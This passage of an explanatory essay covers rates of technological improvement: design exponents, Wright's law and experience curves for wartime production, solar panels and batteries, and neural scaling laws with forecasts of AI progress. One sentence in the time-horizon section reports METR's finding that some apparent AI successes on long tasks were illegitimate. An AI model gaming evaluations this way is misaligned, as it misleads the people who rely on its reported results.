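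The model also implies that each domain's design parameter changes at a constant rate of k/d. Chip features shrank at a rate of about 0.178 a year in the late 1990s, while imec expects the spacing between transistor gates to shrink at about 0.03 a year until the early 2030s. The comparison is rough because these are different dimensions of a chip. If k has stayed the same, d must have risen about sixfold to produce this slowdown. That is as large as a rise from 1 to 6, the entire range that Basnet and Magee consider reasonable. Physical limits on small transistors are a more natural explanation, but the model doesn't include any limits on s.

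### Chips and engines as evidence

Basnet and Magee's direct evidence that a steeper exponent means faster improvement is a comparison between chips and combustion engines. They say the exponent for chips is at least three times the exponent for engines, and chips improve about seven times as fast. If the exponent accounts for a factor of 3, interactions must account for the remaining 7/3, so the interaction parameter for engines would need to be about 2.3 times that for chips.

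A factor of 2.3 is plausible given Whitney's argument that engineers can separate the components of a chip much more easily than those of a machine. But Basnet and Magee's own count of interaction words in patents gives 169 per 100,000 words for engines and 156 for integrated circuits, a ratio of only 1.08. Multiplying this by 3 gives a prediction that chips improve 3.3 times as fast as engines, less than half the observed ratio. The word count is probably a poor guide to d for chips, so this mismatch is only weak evidence against the model, but the count doesn't support the model either.

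The factor that interactions must supply also depends heavily on the exponents.

| Exponent for chips | Exponent for engines | Ratio of exponents | Required ratio of d, engines to chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4, if vertical dimensions shrink too | 1 | 4 | 1.8 |
| −3, computations per second | 1 | 3 | 2.3 |
| −2, transistors per unit of area | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| −3, computations per second | 0.33, at 25% heat loss | 9 | 0.8 |

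The exponent of −2 may be the right one for chips. The measured rate of 0.363 is close to the 0.347 of Moore's law, which describes transistor counts. If the measured series is also a transistor count, the matching exponent should include only density, not the gain from frequency. In the last row, engines would need fewer interactions than chips, the opposite of what we would expect from Whitney's argument.

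Because d is so loosely constrained, the comparison could hardly have contradicted the model. If the exponents differ by a factor of 3 and d can range from 1 to 6 in each domain, the equation allows chips to improve anywhere from half as fast as engines to 18 times as fast.

The same problem affects the claim that the model can explain the full range of rates, which Basnet and Magee put at a factor of about 22. A sixfold range in d and a fourfold range in A give a 24-fold range in rates only if the slowest domain has both the most interactions and the shallowest exponent, and the fastest domain has the fewest interactions and the steepest exponent.

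The rates of improvement of optical telecommunication and electric motors differ by a factor of 21, but their word counts differ by a factor of only 1.65. If the counts are proportional to d, as Basnet and Magee assume, optical telecommunication must have an exponent almost 13 times as large as that of motors. If d varies more than the counts do, the exponents can be closer together, but then interactions explain more of the difference in rates and the exponents explain less.

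### No test across many domains

Basnet and Magee acknowledge that two points are not a rigorous test. They ask for reliable exponents from at least ten domains with different rates of improvement. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

Basnet and Magee's later work concentrated on interactions. The study of patent wording compares rates with d alone, and they refer to scaling there as "the other missing theoretical variable". Basnet's 2016 MIT doctoral thesis, *Modeling technical performance change using design fundamentals*, summarises an empirical test of interactions and a case study of permanent magnets, but the summary mentions no equivalent test of exponents. Four years later, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, co-written by Magee, still described the influence of scaling laws and interactions as a conjecture and used no design exponents in its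 estimates.

In the patent study, the word count explains about 31% of the variance in rates. Benson and Magee expected a perfect theory to explain 80% to 84%, so about half of the variance is still to be explained. Basnet and Magee suggest that scaling could be responsible for part of the scatter. Design exponents may explain some of the remaining variance, but so may any other difference between domains.

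Basnet and Magee also cite broader findings in support of their model: performance improves exponentially, a domain's rate does not depend on how many patents it produces, and the noise in a trend grows with its rate. All three would be just as compatible with r = k/d, which does not include the exponent.

Ten domains would be a bare minimum. With ten, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and a result of 0.63 would be compatible with any true correlation from about 0 to 0.90. If the true correlation were 0.56, as in the patent study, a test with ten domains would miss it about 60% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 23 domains. Using all 28 domains for which Magee and colleagues measured rates would lower the threshold for significance to 0.37.

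### A test that could settle the question

A good test would check the size of the effect as well as its direction. Taking logarithms of the model's equation gives

ln r = ln k + ln|A| − ln d.

Researchers could fit this as a regression across domains. The coefficient of ln|A| should be 1 if the model is right, so that doubling the exponent doubles the rate, and 0 if exponents don't matter. A coefficient of 0.3, even if statistically significant, would mean that exponents matter much less than the model implies, or that the estimates of A contain large errors.

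The researchers would have to set the rule for choosing the design parameter before looking at any rates. They could use volume instead of length for every domain, since that divides every exponent by three and changes only the constant in the regression, but using volume for furnaces and length for chips would bias the result. Domains with no obvious length, such as batteries and hybrid corn, would need their own rule or have to be left out. The engineers who derive the exponents should also not know how fast each domain improves, because someone who knows that chips improve quickly may find the argument for −4 more convincing than the argument for −2.

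The exponent and the rate must refer to the same metric. Transistor density, for example, has an exponent of −2. Multiplying it by frequency changes the exponent to −3 and raises the rate of improvement, because frequency was improving too. If researchers tend to use metrics with more components for technologies that improve quickly, exponents and rates will be correlated partly because of that choice. Limiting every metric to one output and one resource would reduce this problem.

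The exponents should come from designs of different sizes from the same year. Errors in ln|A| would still weaken the correlation. If they vary as much as the true values do, the observed correlation will be about 0.7 times the true one, so a true correlation of 0.79 will be observed as 0.56.

The sample should include domains that separate the effect of the exponent from the general difference between information and energy technologies. Camera sensitivity and telecommunication over electrical cables are both information technologies, but they improve slowly. Shallow exponents in these domains would be good evidence for the model. If the exponents were as steep as those of chips, the model could hold only if both domains also had many more interactions. Design structure matrices for these domains would measure d without depending on the wording of patents.

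Researchers should also record how fast the design parameter itself changed. They could then divide each domain's rate of improvement into parts due to the exponent and the pace of change in s, with a remainder due to materials and other advances. Existing figures suggest the pace may matter more than the exponent. The largest steam turbines in Wilson's data grew by about 6% a year in capacity, or about 2% a year in length if capacity is proportional to volume. Chip features shrank by about 16% a year in the late 1990s. On a logarithmic scale, the chip's dimension changed almost nine times as fast as the turbine's, while its exponent is only about three times that of a typical large vessel or machine.

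## Experience curves and the growth of production

Nobody appears to have tested design exponents across many technologies, but researchers have measured experience exponents for decades. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building a given model of aeroplane in a given plant falls as a power of the number built so far. Researchers later fitted the same relation to the output of whole industries, from beer to memory chips, but they still disagree about whether making more of a product causes its cost to fall.

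### Wright's law

Wright's law has the form

y = B · x^(−w),

where y is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, x is cumulative production (every unit made so far), B is a constant and w is the experience exponent. Suppose w is 1/3 and the 100th aeroplane costs $1 million. The 200th then costs $794,000, the 400th $630,000 and the 800th $500,000. Each doubling cuts the cost by 21%, but the number of aeroplanes needed for the next doubling also doubles.

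Most studies report this percentage, the learning rate, instead of the exponent. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) gives the conversion:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−w).

The name "learning curve" is unfortunate because it implies that learning causes the fall in cost. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) uses the more neutral term "experience curve" for any plot of cost against cumulative production, and reserves "Wright's law" for the hypothesis that the curve is a power law.

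The experience exponent relates cost to cumulative production, whereas the design exponent relates it to design parameters such as size, through the physics of the artifact. A larger furnace costs less per tonne of capacity even if it is the first one the firm has built. Wright's law predicts that a factory's thousandth motor will cost less than its hundredth, even if the design has not changed. Real data often mix the two effects. If each new furnace is larger than the last, an experience exponent fitted to their cost per tonne of capacity includes the gain from size.

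### Sahal's identity

In 1979 Sahal pointed out that two exponential trends are enough to produce Wright's law. Suppose that cost falls at a rate r and cumulative production grows at a rate g:

y = C · e^(−rt) and x = D · e^(gt).

The second equation gives t = ln(x/D)/g. Substituting this into the first removes time altogether:

y = C · (x/D)^(−r/g).

This is a power law with the exponent

w = r/g.

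If cost falls at an exponential rate r of 0.10 per year and cumulative production grows at a rate g of 0.30 per year, the experience exponent w = r/g is 0.33. Cumulative production then doubles every 2.3 years, and cost falls by 21% with each doubling. If g halves to 0.15 while w stays at 0.33, the rate of improvement also halves, to 0.05, because each doubling takes 4.6 years.

This prediction depends on experience causing the fall in cost. If cost falls with time regardless of production, slower production growth changes the exponent but not the rate at which cost falls.

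| After g falls from 0.30 to 0.15 | Rate r | Cost after 20 years | Exponent fitted to the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost depends on experience | 0.05 | 37% of the initial cost | 0.33 |
| Cost depends on time | 0.10 | 14% of the initial cost | 0.67 |

Wright's law predicts that cost will fall exponentially over time only while cumulative production grows exponentially. If a factory makes the same number of units every year, its eleventh year adds 10% to the total and its twenty-first adds 5%. With w = 0.33, cost falls by 3.1% in the eleventh year and by 1.6% in the twenty-first.

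The identity holds for any input that grows exponentially, including the computing power used to train AI models.

### The test on 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, checked the identity on 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data on unit cost and production for each. They compared the exponent from a direct fit of cost against cumulative production with the ratio r/g from the two trends over time. The two values were close to equal across the technologies.

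This agreement is weaker evidence for learning than it may seem. When cost and cumulative production both follow exponential trends, plotting one against the other must give a power law with exponent r/g, whatever caused the trends. The finding that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case is more informative, and it also explains why Wright's law and a simple time trend forecast costs about equally well in the same study. Nagy and colleagues say that researchers would need enough technologies whose production did not grow exponentially to tell the two apart, and the database did not have them.

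Large fluctuations in the growth of cumulative production are rare, partly because a running total smooths out changes in annual output. Suppose cumulative production normally grows by 35% a year. If factories make only half as many units as expected one year, the total still grows by 17.5%. Lafond and colleagues show that, if Wright's law is correct, large fluctuations in this growth make the exponent easier to estimate, which gives the law's forecasts an advantage over a time trend. In their data on 51 products, growth usually did not fluctuate that much.

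### Successive designs and single factories

Magee and colleagues found that Sahal's identity also holds for patents and revenue, provided that the trends fit well. In the 2016 version of the work, they report that the power law fitted to patents had an R² below 0.5 in 9 of the 28 domains. They analysed production and revenue only for integrated circuits, so these poor fits are evidence against patents as a measure of effort more than against Wright's law.

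They conclude that time is the better guide when the data come from a succession of designs, and that experience may be more relevant to a single design in a given factory. Wright's original claim was about one model made in one plant. The cost of Ford's Model T also followed Wright's law quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*. A new design, by contrast, can use a better material or a discovery from another field, which may arrive regardless of how many units of the old design the factory has made.

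*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* explains that a time trend captures the combined effect of science, ideas from other technologies, rising production and the way components interact. Because rising production is one of these causes, a good fit to time doesn't rule out learning from experience.

### How falling prices can imitate learning

Experience curves have a further problem, which is that causation can run from cost to production. When a product gets cheaper, people buy more of it. The economist William Nordhaus built a small model to show what this does to a fitted exponent. In the notation used here, it has two equations:

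r = u + w · g,

g = m + ε · r.

Cost falls at a rate r, partly because of experience and partly because of other progress, u. Production grows at a rate g, partly because the market expands at a rate m for reasons unrelated to price, and partly because each 1% fall in price raises demand by ε%. In the model, price equals cost, and production and cumulative production grow at the same rate.

An analyst who plots cost against cumulative production finds the exponent r/g. Solving the two equations gives

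r/g = (u + w · m) / (m + ε · u).

Suppose there is no learning (w = 0), u and m are both 0.05, and ε is 2. Cost then falls at a rate of 0.05 a year and production grows at 0.15. The fitted exponent is 0.33, which looks like an ordinary learning rate of 21%, although making more units has no effect on cost. If the true exponent is 0.10, with the other values unchanged, the fitted one is 0.37. In this model, the fitted exponent is too high whenever other progress is positive and the feedback between cost and demand is not explosive (w · ε is below 1).

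When production grows exponentially, the effects of time and experience are hard to separate, even in a regression that includes both. Nordhaus found that adding a time trend could change the estimated exponent by more than a factor of ten.

### Evidence from the Second World War

To separate the two explanations, researchers need demand that does not depend on price and production that does not grow exponentially. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found both in American military production during the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what the fighting required. Defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, but output later levelled off and fell.

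Data from the years of expansion alone would not have been enough to separate the effects of experience and time. Between January 1942 and January 1944, the monthly growth rate of Air Force production had a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points, but the growth rate of cumulative production had a standard deviation of only 0.6. The later slowdown made the two effects easier to tell apart.

They used three datasets, and estimated the experience exponent with and without a time trend.

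| Data | Exponent, no time trend | Exponent, with time trend | Fall per doubling, with time trend | Share of decline due to time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 0.25 | 0.22 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 0.10 | 0.055 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices of War Department branches | 0.19 | 0.11 | 7% | 54% |

A study of wartime production concluded that experience and other progress contributed about equally to the fall in costs. This is the best evidence of its kind that experience lowers costs, because battlefield needs drove the orders, not falling prices. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* cites the study as showing that cumulative experience drove the decline in prices, but the study attributed only about half of the decline to experience.

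Even that half is uncertain. Labour hours can fall because a factory has bought more machinery, whose cost the hours don't include. In the contract prices, the effect of experience disappeared when each branch had its own time trend, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original result. The researchers also had to guess how much experience manufacturers had before the war. Other plausible guesses raise the share due to the time trend to at most about 70%.

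Experience may also matter less in other settings than it did during the war. Wartime manufacturers mostly mass-produced fixed designs, for which Magee and colleagues would expect experience to matter most. It could matter less for a technology that improves mainly through new designs.

### Annual production and economies of scale

Cumulative production may also stand in for the current size of an industry. Under Goddard's law, proposed in 1982, unit cost is a power of annual production q rather than of the running total:

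y = B · q^(−h).

Goddard's law relates a technology's unit cost to its annual production, q, through an exponent h that measures economies of scale. Wright's law relates unit cost to cumulative production, x, through an exponent w. When production grows exponentially, q and x grow at the same rate, so the two laws fit equally well and h equals w.

Economies of scale can produce a substantial learning rate even if producers learn nothing from experience. Under the six-tenths rule, a plant's cost per unit of capacity falls with an exponent of 0.4. If the typical plant grows in proportion to the industry's cumulative output, the experience curve for plant cost has a learning rate of 24%. In this case, the experience exponent comes entirely from the geometry behind design exponents.

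The laws make different predictions when production falls, because annual production drops while cumulative production keeps rising. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September. Output had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour hours per car continued to fall, whereas Goddard's law predicts that they would rise. At Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle, however, an earlier study found that productivity stopped growing when production slowed.

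Across the three wartime datasets, monthly output had almost no effect on cost once Lafond and colleagues accounted for experience and time. This counts against Goddard's law for existing factories. It is weaker evidence about the gains from building larger factories, because a factory that produces less for a few months is still the same size.

### Solar panels and batteries

Solar panels are the most familiar modern example of Wright's law. *ITRPV 17 Edition* (2026), a roadmap from the German engineering association VDMA, puts their learning rate at 26% for 1976 to 2025, despite a slight increase in price. *Photovoltaics Report* (2026), from the German solar research institute Fraunhofer ISE, gives 26.7%.

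The learning rate depends heavily on the period. TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025* reports that the same roadmap finds a rate of 40.8% for 2006 to 2025. The exponent is 0.43 for the full period and 0.76 for 2006 to 2025. If cumulative production rises another tenfold, the price falls by 63% with the lower exponent and by 82% with the higher one.

The curve may be steeper because it starts from unusually high prices. Nagy and colleagues noted that expensive materials had pushed up solar costs in the years before 2009. Prices also include profit margins, so they can fall faster than costs when competition increases. The price may also depend partly on time, in which case the fitted exponent would rise if production growth slowed, as in the earlier example.

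Economists have tried to isolate the effect of experience on battery costs. In *Drive Down the Cost*, Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025) compared electric-car battery suppliers between 2013 and 2020, contrasting those whose batteries went into generously subsidized cars with those whose batteries did not. Subsidies increase a supplier's output for reasons other than its own efficiency, so if its costs then fall faster, experience is a likely cause.

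One estimate is that battery costs fell by 9.2% each time a supplier doubled its cumulative output, after accounting for industry-wide technological progress, economies of scale and input costs. Simple experience curves for lithium-ion cells have given about 20%, but they use the whole industry's output, so the figures are not directly comparable. *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a research brief from SCCEI at Stanford University, attributes 42% of the total decline in battery costs over the period to experience and 34% to industry-wide technology.

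These shares are sensitive to the details of the model. In the January 2025 version, Barwick and colleagues estimated a learning rate of 7.5%, and technology contributed more than experience (39.9% against 35.5%). Battery costs are trade secrets, so the researchers had to infer them from car prices, using assumptions about how carmakers and suppliers bargain. In both versions, experience accounts for a substantial share of the decline but well under all of it, much as in the wartime study.

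Recent price falls are also too fast for experience alone to explain. Dardour and Zamora (2026) report that the installed cost of large four-hour battery storage fell by close to 30% in 2025. If cost falls by 9.2% with each doubling of cumulative output, that output would have had to grow 13-fold in a single year. Even at 20% per doubling, it would have had to triple.

### Speeding up progress by buying more

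How much a government can speed up progress by buying a product depends on why the product's cost is falling. For example, a government could order enough of the technology with r = 0.10 and g = 0.30 to double its cumulative production at once.

| Cause of the decline | True exponent | Fall in cost from the order | Progress brought forward by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience alone | 0.33 | 21% | 2.3 years |
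| Half experience, half other progress | 0.17 | 11% | 1.2 years |
| Other progress alone | 0 | none | none |

If other progress is the only cause of the falling price, the government would have paid 9.5% less per unit by waiting a year.

A single large order has only a temporary effect on cost, even if experience is the sole cause of falling costs. If production otherwise continues as before, cumulative output grows 20-fold over the next ten years, and the order becomes a small part of the total. Cost after ten years is 1.6% lower than it would have been without the order. The order has a lasting effect only if it leads to further sales.

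Lower prices attract more buyers, which biases experience curves but also makes a subsidy more powerful if learning is real. In Barwick and colleagues' simulations, subsidies without learning raise electric-car sales by 28% between 2013 and 2020, and learning without subsidies raises them by 95%. Together they raise sales by 204%, compared with 123% if the two effects simply added up.

The effect of government purchases also depends on whose products the government buys. In the January version of the battery study, a unit made by another firm reduced a supplier's costs by only 4.4% as much as a unit the supplier made itself, and the estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. An order divided among many suppliers may therefore produce less learning per firm than the growth of the whole industry suggests.

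Timing matters too, because cumulative production takes fewer units to double when few have been made. From 2016, China limited its subsidies to cars with batteries from approved domestic suppliers. Barwick and colleagues estimate that the rule helped those suppliers catch up while they still had much to learn, but would have left China worse off if introduced five years later.

The wartime results also varied widely between products, and for some, experience made little difference to cost. Lafond and colleagues therefore advise governments to check a product's own record before trying to make it cheaper by buying more. They also recommend supporting innovation more broadly, since much of the decline in cost did not come from experience with the product.

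## Neural scaling exponents and the pace of AI progress

A neural scaling law has the same mathematical form as an experience curve, but relates an AI model's error to the computing power, or compute, used to train it. The compute exponent is small, usually below 0.2, so ten times the compute removes only about 10% to 30% of the reducible error. AI has still improved quickly, largely because developers have multiplied training compute by about five every year.

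### The scaling law for loss

A language model trains by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a typical probability of 50%, and a loss of 1.9 to 15%. Loss can't fall to zero, because several different words could often come next. The scaling law describes how the rest of it falls:

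L = E + K · C^(−a).

Here L is the loss, C is training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), K is a constant and a is the compute exponent. E is the irreducible loss, and K · C^(−a) is the reducible loss.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an influential version of the law in 2020, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised it in 2022. Both groups expressed loss in terms of the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers in a model) and the number of training tokens D. Hoffmann's version is

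L = E + c₁/N^α + c₂/D^β,

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The second term is the loss that comes from a limited model, and the third is the loss that comes from limited text.

Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, shows how the compute exponent follows from α and β. Training takes about 6ND operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to train on less text. The best division keeps the two reducible terms in balance as compute grows. If N grows as C^n, then D grows as C^(1−n), and the terms shrink together only if αn = β(1 − n). Solving for n and multiplying by α gives

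a = αβ/(α + β).

Hoffmann's published values, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, give a compute exponent of 0.154. This is lower than either because additional compute must be split between a larger model and more text.

Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and training data. Kaplan's group found that the dataset could grow more slowly than the model, as N^0.74, so a model ten times as large needed only about 5.5 times as much text. Hoffmann's group found that the two should grow about equally. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of scaling studies, reports that later researchers reproduced both results and traced the disagreement to details such as the learning-rate schedule and which parameters to count.

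### Why estimates of the exponent differ

Published compute exponents differ by a factor of about three. *The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025) treats 0.048 as typical of large language models, and Lu's 2026 paper uses 0.063. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured 0.093 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), close to the 0.092 to 0.106 that Tomer Porian and colleagues had found with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Hoffmann's 0.154 came from a different tokenizer and different text.

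| Compute exponent a | Fall in reducible loss with ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.048 | 10% | 1.9 million-fold |
| 0.063 | 14% | 60,000-fold |
| 0.093 | 19% | 1,700-fold |
| 0.154 | 30% | 90-fold |

Much of the disagreement comes from the irreducible loss, which the formula behind the 0.048 leaves out. Suppose a model's loss is 3.9, and ten times the compute brings it down to 3.5. With no irreducible loss, the exponent is 0.047. Gundlach's group subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9. In this example, the remaining loss would fall from 2.0 to 1.6, giving an exponent of 0.097. The subtraction roughly doubles the exponent but makes the forecast less optimistic. After another thousandfold increase in compute, the first fit predicts a loss of 2.53 and the second a loss of 2.72.

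Readers often can't check the choices behind a published scaling law. Of the 51 papers Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 quantify a scaling law, but only 28 describe how the curve was fitted and 19 provide the analysis code. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues tried to repeat one of Hoffmann's fits and could not recover the published parameters.

Most studies that gave their number of data points had fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 papers reported training a model with more than 2 billion parameters. Researchers haven't agreed on how far beyond the data a fitted law remains accurate. As with furnaces and turbines, a narrow range of sizes leaves the slope uncertain.

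### A small exponent with a fast-growing input

The identity that links a design exponent to a rate of improvement also applies to neural scaling, where reducible loss falls at a yearly rate equal to the compute exponent times the growth rate of compute.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Fivefold growth is a logarithmic rate of 1.61 a year. With a = 0.15, reducible loss falls at a logarithmic rate of 0.15 × 1.61 = 0.24 a year, or 21% a year. With a = 0.093, it falls by 14% a year.

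In the earlier example, the exponent for chips was twenty times as large in magnitude as the one for neural scaling (−3 against 0.15). Chips improved only about twice as fast, at a rate of 0.535 a year, because training compute has grown nine times as fast as feature size shrank (0.178 a year). If compute had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, an exponent of 0.15 would have cut reducible loss by 5% a year.

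Higher spending accounts for most of the growth in compute. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year, while AI chip performance per dollar rises by 49% a year. If spending on training stopped growing and chips kept improving at that pace, reducible loss would fall by about 6% a year instead of 21%.

Spending can't outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Leading developers' computing power has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the total, but Epoch AI expects its growth to depend more directly on total chip production once that share is large. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, an exponent of 0.15 gives an annual cut of 13%.

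### Algorithmic efficiency

Developers also find ways to reach the same performance with less compute, such as better model designs and training methods. Researchers express these gains in algorithmic efficiency as a multiplier on compute: if a new method needs a third of the compute, each operation counts as three of the old ones. The product of physical compute and this multiplier is effective compute. Since growth rates of multiplied quantities add, reducible loss falls at

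a × (growth rate of compute + growth rate of efficiency).

With a = 0.15, fivefold growth in compute and a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, reducible loss falls by 33% a year.

The threefold figure is close to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They took Hoffmann's formula, let the effective size of both model and dataset grow exponentially with the year of publication, and fitted it to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. The 90% interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, equivalent to yearly gains of 64-fold to 1.5-fold.

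Later estimates have not narrowed the range much. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites efficiency gains of about sixfold a year for modern models, and *The Closing Window* (2026) reports published estimates from threefold to 60-fold. Reducible loss would fall by 40% a year at sixfold and by 57% at 60-fold. Uncertainty about efficiency therefore matters about as much as uncertainty about the exponent.

Lu argues in the 2025 paper that progress would practically stop without gains in efficiency. In Lu's example, reducing a model's loss from 1.0 to 0.68 takes about 3,000 times the compute if the exponent is 0.048. With a constant power budget and no improvement in efficiency, a developer would need to run the same machines for about 3,000 years. If efficiency improves exponentially, so does cumulative compute, and the developer reaches the target in about 20 years if compute per unit of energy doubles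 every two years, or in six years if it doubles every six months.

The argument's arithmetic is correct, but efficiency played a smaller role in the past than it implies, because power budgets have not been constant and developers have raised compute mostly by spending more. The example is also sensitive to the exponent. With 0.15 instead of 0.048, the same fall in loss takes only 13 times the compute. And if the text has an irreducible loss of 1.9, as in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, no gain in efficiency would bring the loss down to 0.68. Lu corrects this last problem in the 2026 paper by applying the equation only to reducible loss.

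### Whether efficiency gains depend on scale

Adding the two growth rates assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho's group warned that this might be wrong. Their trend implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they found no gain as large as 10,000-fold between any two models in their data.

Gundlach's group tried to measure the gain experimentally by training small language models and removing one innovation at a time, such as a newer activation function or a better optimizer, to see how much more compute the model then needed. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. Together, all of them, including the move to the transformer, the design behind present-day language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the individual savings. Even with generous allowances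 for better data and other changes the group did not test, the total factor was below 100.

The transformer replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The transformer's advantage widens as compute grows because it has a steeper compute exponent. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

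When a new design has a steeper scaling exponent than the old one, training it on more compute can look like steady progress in algorithms, even if nobody invents anything else. If the old design has exponent a₁ and the new one a₂, the factor by which the new design reduces the compute needed grows in proportion to C^(a₂/a₁ − 1), where C is the new design's training compute. If the new exponent is 25% steeper and compute grows fivefold each year, the measured efficiency gain rises by 50% a year.

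The group extrapolates that, at 2023 compute levels, the transformer accounts for a 352-fold gain and the switch from Kaplan's division of compute to Hoffmann's for another 3.7-fold. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold total on a logarithmic scale. At about 10^16 FLOP, a tiny training run by current standards, the total may be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives in ten years.

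The rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on which old method researchers use for comparison. In one example from the paper, the efficiency of successive models rises by 63% a year compared with an LSTM but does not rise compared with an ordinary transformer.

The extrapolation is long, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs at scale, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains were largest at large scales but suggests another reason: researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they could look for algorithms that work better at a fixed scale, and the slowdown would then hold back algorithmic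 progress less than the historical pattern implies.

### From loss to ability

Loss is a poor measure of what a model can do. It depends on the text and the tokenizer, so the same model has different losses on different datasets. It also averages over all tokens, most of which have little to do with whether a model can prove a theorem or repair a program. And much of the recent progress came after pretraining, the stage that loss measures. Gundlach's group cites an estimate that training models to reason at length before answering was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though each answer then takes more compute.

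METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability by the task time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability. METR times people on more than a hundred software tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve to its success rate against task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

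The length of task that models complete half the time, called their time horizon, has grown much faster than loss has fallen. Suppose a long task consists of many steps, and the model fails at each step with a small probability. The horizon is then inversely proportional to that probability. If the failure rate fell in line with reducible loss, by 33% a year, the horizon would grow 1.5-fold a year. Horizons have instead doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year.

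The measure's tasks come mostly from software, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its suite has too few tasks that long. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR judged that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. It also reports that several of the newest models still had no published horizon in October 2026.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more kinds of ability. It combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model, while also estimating each benchmark's difficulty. Globaia explains that the scale is arbitrary, with Epoch AI setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that only differences between scores are meaningful. A rise from 150 to 164 is therefore not a 9% improvement, and it is impossible to calculate a yearly percentage improvement or a power-law exponent from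 the index, as one could for watts per kilogram.

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. Training compute grew about fivefold a year throughout, so compute growth alone does not explain the acceleration.

Comparing models that differ only in size helps estimate how much compute contributes. Meta trained its three Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so the one with 405 billion parameters took about 50 times the compute of the one with 8 billion. They scored 129 and 115, a difference of about 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, fivefold annual growth in compute would add 5 to 6 points a year. The estimate is rough because the 90% interval for the smallest model runs from 104 to 121, and because a larger model would have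 gained more if it had also trained on more text.

In mid-September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, the highest on the index at the time. Extrapolating the trend fitted to models released up to June gave almost exactly that score, with a 90% interval of 162 to 171. The match was this close partly by luck, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can shift earlier scores by a few points.

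### If compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used the link between compute and time horizon to ask what would happen if compute grew more slowly. Their forecast comes down to one equation:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth).

All growth rates here are logarithmic. Suppose horizons double every seven months while compute grows fourfold a year. If compute growth slows to twofold a year, its rate halves, because ln 2 is half of ln 4. The growth rate of horizons halves too, so they double every 14 months. If compute growth instead slowed from fivefold a year to 2.5-fold, the current growth in chip sales, the doubling time would lengthen from 7 months to about 12.

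The equation follows from two assumptions. First, the horizon is a power law in effective compute, so it grows at

γ × (growth of compute + growth of efficiency),

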